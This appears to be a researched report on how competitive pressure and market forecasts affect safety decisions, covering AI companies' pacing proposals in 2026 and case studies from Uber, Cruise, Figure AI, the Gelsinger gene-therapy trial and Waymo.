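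His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, though they may need governments' help because the law restricts some kinds of coordination. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, slowing development would depend on others, as it did in a June report in which the company offered to pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

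Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down and promised to accept evaluators too. He had already told staff that he was open to slowing but worried that competitors would not coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. SpaceX's Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse of the newest systems, but it would also leave rivals unsure of each other's progress, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

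On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in response to the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company explained that its call for pacing applied to future models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon, and not to the models then available. This is consistent with Amodei's statement that pacing does not mean halting technical progress, but harder to reconcile with his demand that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models. Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when he wrote the essay, so the release date shows that Anthropic was unwilling to hold it back, but shows little about how carefully the company had tested it.

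The American government did not impose a slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The White House Accord, which AI and chip companies signed that month, provides for safety audits but not for a slower pace. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if the company's promises allow it to continue development when its rivals do, it could comply fully while still racing them.

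Some critics suspected that the companies' warnings were marketing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of them could be publicity as Anthropic and OpenAI approached the stock market. But AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's essay, which a company planning to sell its own shares within weeks would be unlikely to want. Still, a coordinated slowdown might not cost the leading companies much. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that cuts capability research uses 51 percent of its computing power to serve customers, up from at most 34 percent. A company that had been turning away work for lack of computers could then earn higher profits for a while, and its rivals could not use the time to overtake it.

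### Companies that held back

OpenAI provides the best evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety. On 28 September it stopped the planned October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only six days earlier, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to respond. The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Safety may not have been the only motive. After the Hugging Face incident, another failure could have lost the company customers and brought in regulators.

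Altman also signalled that OpenAI would delay its own share sale because of safety risks. This is weaker evidence, because the delay could also be ordinary financial caution. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic. A later listing also doesn't slow research, although managers who don't have to publish quarterly reports can delay a product with less embarrassment.

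The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the last one. The step matters more for Moonshot than it would for Anthropic, because people can download Moonshot's model and run it where the company can't monitor them.

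Safety may also help companies win customers. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and Anthropic told investors that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems. Spending patterns partly fit this idea. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models processed more than half of the text in August, while Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money. Customers evidently pay extra for Claude, but it is unclear from these figures whether they do so for reliability or for better answers.

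Reliability is also only part of safety. Customers have much less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, and Anthropic's statement that the returns on its safety spending are unclear suggests that they don't yet pay much for it.

### Profit, national rivalry and the wish to lead

A company may hurry because it expects large profits, fears China, or believes it is more careful than its competitors, and from the outside these motives can look the same. Amodei's essay contains all three ideas. He blames commercial incentives for a possible "race to the bottom", worries about leaving AI to authoritarian powers, and presents Anthropic as proof that a company can build carefully and succeed.

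The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would accept a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and acting against companies that copy American models by training on their output. Trump made a cruder argument for staying ahead when he said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

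How much this condition matters depends on the size of the American lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten it. But the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by about four months. If that gap is right and Chinese companies kept up their pace, an American pause of a year or two would put them ahead. Their pace might slow, though, since some of their progress probably comes from copying American models. The American lead may also be larger than four months, because the estimate doesn't cover American companies' unreleased systems.

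The belief that a safer company should lead is older than the forecasts. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety in 2021, two years before McKinsey's report on generative AI. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes their view that leading on safety requires building advanced models. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes how the company was still telling investors in 2026 that making AI safer meant making it more powerful. Some employees take the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent.

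The belief justifies building powerful models more easily than selling them quickly, because researchers can study a dangerous model without offering it to millions of customers. Anthropic would presumably answer that sales pay for the research, but by that reasoning the belief and the profit motive lead to the same release date.

The motives would lead to different choices in some situations. The table shows what a company would probably do if it had only one motive.

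| Situation | Expected profit | Rivalry between countries | Belief that a safer company should lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected market shrinks by 90 percent | Slow down | Keep going, perhaps with government money | Keep going as far as its funds allow |
| American developers agree to slow down, but Chinese ones don't | Slow down if Chinese products would win few customers | Keep going | Keep going if it thinks Chinese developers are less careful |
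| A more careful American competitor takes the lead | Speed up | Keep the same pace | Slow down, or help the competitor |

Nobody has yet observed a leading AI company in the last of these situations. Anthropic's commitment to match its most careful competitors before going ahead fits the belief better than the profit motive, but the commitment hasn't been tested. An offer to slow down if everyone else does doesn't help distinguish the motives, because a company with any of them could sensibly make it.

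Market forecasts affect expected profit most directly, so a smaller forecast would slow a company mainly to the extent that profit drives it. Forecasts can also support other motives. American officials have used trillion-dollar estimates to argue that the United States must not lose to China, and a company that wants to lead for the sake of safety needs investors, who want to know how large the market will be.

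## Cases from self-driving cars, robots and gene therapy

When an accident leads to an inquiry or a lawsuit, investigators can demand the emails, test records and testimony that companies normally keep private. Cases from self-driving cars, humanoid robots and gene therapy therefore contain more detail about individual safety decisions than AI companies' policies and prospectuses do.

### Uber's year-end goal

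Uber was losing a great deal of money when it set up a self-driving unit in 2015, and driverless cars could remove the cost of paying drivers. Morris wrote in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (2018) that many observers thought the company's future depended on the project.

Uber's internal forecasts are public because Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, sued Uber over trade secrets. *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (Bratic, 2017) describes them. Uber paid Bratic as an expert and wanted to show that it owed Waymo very little. Between May and September 2016, Uber's projection of its self-driving fleet in 2019 rose from 13,000 vehicles to more than 75,000. Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving unit, testified that such results were "highly speculative" and changed with the analysts' assumptions.

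In January 2016 an Uber manager, Ningjun Qi, had also estimated the extra profit from launching one to two years sooner. Waymo's expert used her estimate to claim that Uber stood to gain $1.69 billion from the trade secrets. Her analysis is unusual because companies rarely reveal how much they think launching sooner is worth. But Qi testified that nobody reviewed it and that Uber never used it. Uber had a reason to play it down in court, but there is no good evidence that executives relied on it.

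Uber planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018. Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018) reports that Uber's Eric Meyhofer expected to remove the backup drivers at about the same time as competitors. "We're going aggressively too," he said, though he promised to wait until Uber had proved the cars safe.

Uber's self-driving cars were far from ready. Autofile (2018), citing an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 20 km between human interventions in Arizona, while Waymo's cars averaged nearly 9,000 km in California. The roads and counting rules may have differed, but probably not by enough to explain a 450-fold gap. Uber's staff were under growing pressure to meet their year-end goal and impress senior executives.

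In autumn 2017 Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, despite some employees' safety concerns. Previously, one person watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber later told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simpler, and that using one person per car let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

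### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked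 up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together. The interference was therefore fixable, though fixing it earlier would have taken engineers' time.

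The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use, so it knew that lone operators might not watch the road. Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that a manager warned the unit's top executives about dangerous software five days before the crash.

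The NTSB did not list deadlines or market forecasts among the causes. Its inquiry provides strong evidence that Uber gave up a safeguard to test faster. The evidence that the year-end goal contributed comes from employees and leaked documents, and nobody has traced the decision to the forecast of 75,000 cars.

### What Cruise left out

General Motors told investors in 2021 that Cruise, its robotaxi company, could bring in $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

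GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with a California regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They found that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In briefings that day, staff played or tried to play the full video for regulators, but poor internet connections probably interrupted it in three meetings. Staff did not mention the dragging in those briefings, although employees said they discussed it fully with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments the same day. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident.

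The law firm criticized an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators" (Fortune, 2024). Its lawyers did not find enough evidence to conclude that Cruise meant to deceive regulators in the briefings, according to CBT News. Cruise later admitted giving the federal road safety agency a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The two conclusions can both be right, because the lawyers assessed the briefings and prosecutors charged the company over a written report. But the lawyers worked for the companies under investigation and did not interview the regulators.

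The Cruise case is weak evidence that large forecasts make companies release products too early. Quinn Emanuel's review did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, and the failures it described came after the crash. Cruise needed to keep its permits to meet its $50 billion forecast, so it had a strong motive to play down an accident, but the findings do not show that anyone was thinking about the forecast.

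### A safety plan shown to investors

The humanoid robot maker Figure AI reached a valuation of $39 billion in September 2025, when analysts were forecasting a market worth trillions. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company that November. He alleges that Figure dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

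Gruendel says he warned Figure AI's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots could kill, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). One robot had allegedly malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. He also says he presented a safety plan to two potential investors who later funded the company, and that managers cut the plan back in the month the funding round closed. *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, Kalil's blog post about the complaint, describes further claims that managers blocked protective measures because they would make the robot less impressive to investors.

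Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, according to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint. He says the company told him the reason was a change of business direction. dev.ua reports that Figure rejected his allegations and told CNBC it had dismissed him for poor performance. Public reports of a ruling or of the suit's progress in 2026 are hard to find, so his allegations remain one side's claims.

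If Gruendel's account is right, investors' interest gave Figure a reason to have a detailed safety plan, and closing the funding round removed some of the reason to keep it. Investors could reduce that problem by paying in stages, with each payment depending on work the company had promised, such as certifying the robot's emergency stop.

### Jesse Gelsinger's death

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or correcting genes, often using a modified virus to carry them into the patient's cells. In the 1990s it was seen as a possible "cure-all", according to WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still*. The enthusiasm was more about medical promise than a particular market forecast, and there is no known launch deadline like Uber's.

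Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a relatively mild form of a rare liver disorder. He volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania to help people with more severe forms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The virus used in the treatment triggered an immune reaction, and he died on 17 September 1999, four days after receiving it.

According to a textbook chapter by Steinbrook, James Wilson, who led the research, had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his gene-therapy discoveries. *The Wall Street Journal* later valued Wilson's shares at $13.5 million, though Wilson says he made much less. The university's documents from when it approved his stake implied a value of $28.5 million to $33 million.

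According to Progress Educational Trust, the US government alleged that the researchers failed to stop the trial when serious side effects first appeared, did not warn volunteers properly and falsely suggested that earlier patients had benefited. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* reports that the university agreed to pay $517,496 in February 2005, and that it and the researchers maintained they had acted lawfully.

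Wilson's financial interest is well documented, but the settlement didn't establish that it influenced any decision about the trial. A researcher with no shares might also have pressed on to help patients, or to be first, like the structural biologists who rushed their most promising proteins. The case is better evidence that a university let a researcher with a large financial interest lead a risky trial.

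### Waymo's slower start

The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2013 that autonomous vehicles could be worth up to $1.9 trillion a year by 2025, and that forecast applied to Waymo as much as to Uber. Waymo also cared about being ahead, since it sued Uber partly over the value of its lead. Yet Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did not announce its first million miles with nobody at the wheel until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023).

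Waymo then grew much faster. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo's total driverless miles rose from 220 million at the end of March 2026 to 270 million at the end of June, or about a million miles every two days.

Waymo could afford to wait because Alphabet made large profits from advertising, while Uber needed a way to stop losing money. An internal Waymo document that Bratic quotes also listed the risk that a bad accident would lose the public's trust. This is direct evidence that a company can see a valuable market as a reason for care, but listing the risk doesn't show that Waymo slowed down to reduce it.

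Waymo says that over those 270 million miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo (2026) counts crashes regardless of fault, so the company can't improve its figures by blaming other drivers.

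The main dispute is over how far these results extend. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are rare. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles would involve around three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes alone. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo does the analysis itself, although some of the research has passed peer review and the company must report crashes to federal authorities. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on the roads where they operate, but much weaker evidence about deaths.

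### What the cases can and cannot show

| Case | Safety decision | Evidence that speed or money mattered | Evidence that a market forecast mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Use one person in each test car instead of two | Uber said the change let it run more cars | Forecasts existed, but no record ties them to the decision |
| Cruise | Leave the dragging out of briefings | Leaders wanted to correct press reports | None beyond GM's motive to protect its forecast |
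| Figure AI (alleged) | Cut back a safety plan | The plan had helped to raise money | None |
| Gelsinger trial (alleged) | Continue after serious side effects | The lead researcher had a stake in a related company | None |

The Uber case shows most clearly that pressure to move quickly can reduce safety. The pressure affected ordinary staffing and engineering decisions, each of which had a plausible reason. The tablet did simplify the operator's work, and the radars could interfere with each other. A manager could approve both changes without thinking they increased the danger, even though together they left one person as the last safeguard.

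Cases like these can't show how often companies hurry, because investigators choose them after something has gone wrong. Suppose 100 companies are testing risky products and 50 of them hurry. If one in ten of the hurried companies and one in 50 of the others have a serious accident, there will be about six accidents, five at hurried companies. Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that more than 80 percent of companies hurry, when only half do.

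Choosing Waymo because it has done well creates the opposite problem. The comparison leaves out careful companies that ran out of money before launching and hurried ones that were lucky. Waymo and Uber also had similar market forecasts and very different records, so the forecasts can't explain the difference. Finances, management and technical ability are better explanations, although the forecasts may have made both companies move faster.

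### Whether accidents made later companies more careful

The accidents destroyed much of the forecast value. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Cruise paused its service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off 24 percent of its workforce. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, six years before the target date of its $50 billion forecast.

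Uber became more careful. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had a safety department and two people in each car again, and the cars drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. There is less evidence that rivals or regulators slowed down. The Drive's *Waymo pushes ahead with autonomous ride hailing service plans despite Uber crash* (2018) reports that Waymo announced a commercial launch in Arizona just over a week after Herzberg's death. The NTSB found in November 2019 that Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process for testing self-driving cars.

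The incentive to be careful depends on who loses business after an accident. Uber and Cruise suffered most of the commercial damage from their own crashes, while Waymo kept expanding. That should encourage care, because the company that causes an accident bears most of the loss. In gene therapy, the losses spread further. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit* (2005) reports that the whole field lost momentum after Gelsinger's death, though it was recovering by 2005. This spread of losses to rivals is the hazard externality from the race models, and it weakens each team's reason to be careful.

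Large targets for self-driving cars have returned. Bloomberg Government's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) reports that Uber wants an eventual fleet of 100,000 autonomous vehicles, more than it had projected for 2019. *Uber License to Kill* (2026), by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, argues that an initiative promoted by Uber would let the company introduce robotaxis faster without fear of liability for negligence. The group is a committed opponent of Uber, so its reading needs checking against the initiative's text. If the group is right, the initiative would weaken one of Uber's main financial reasons to avoid another crash.
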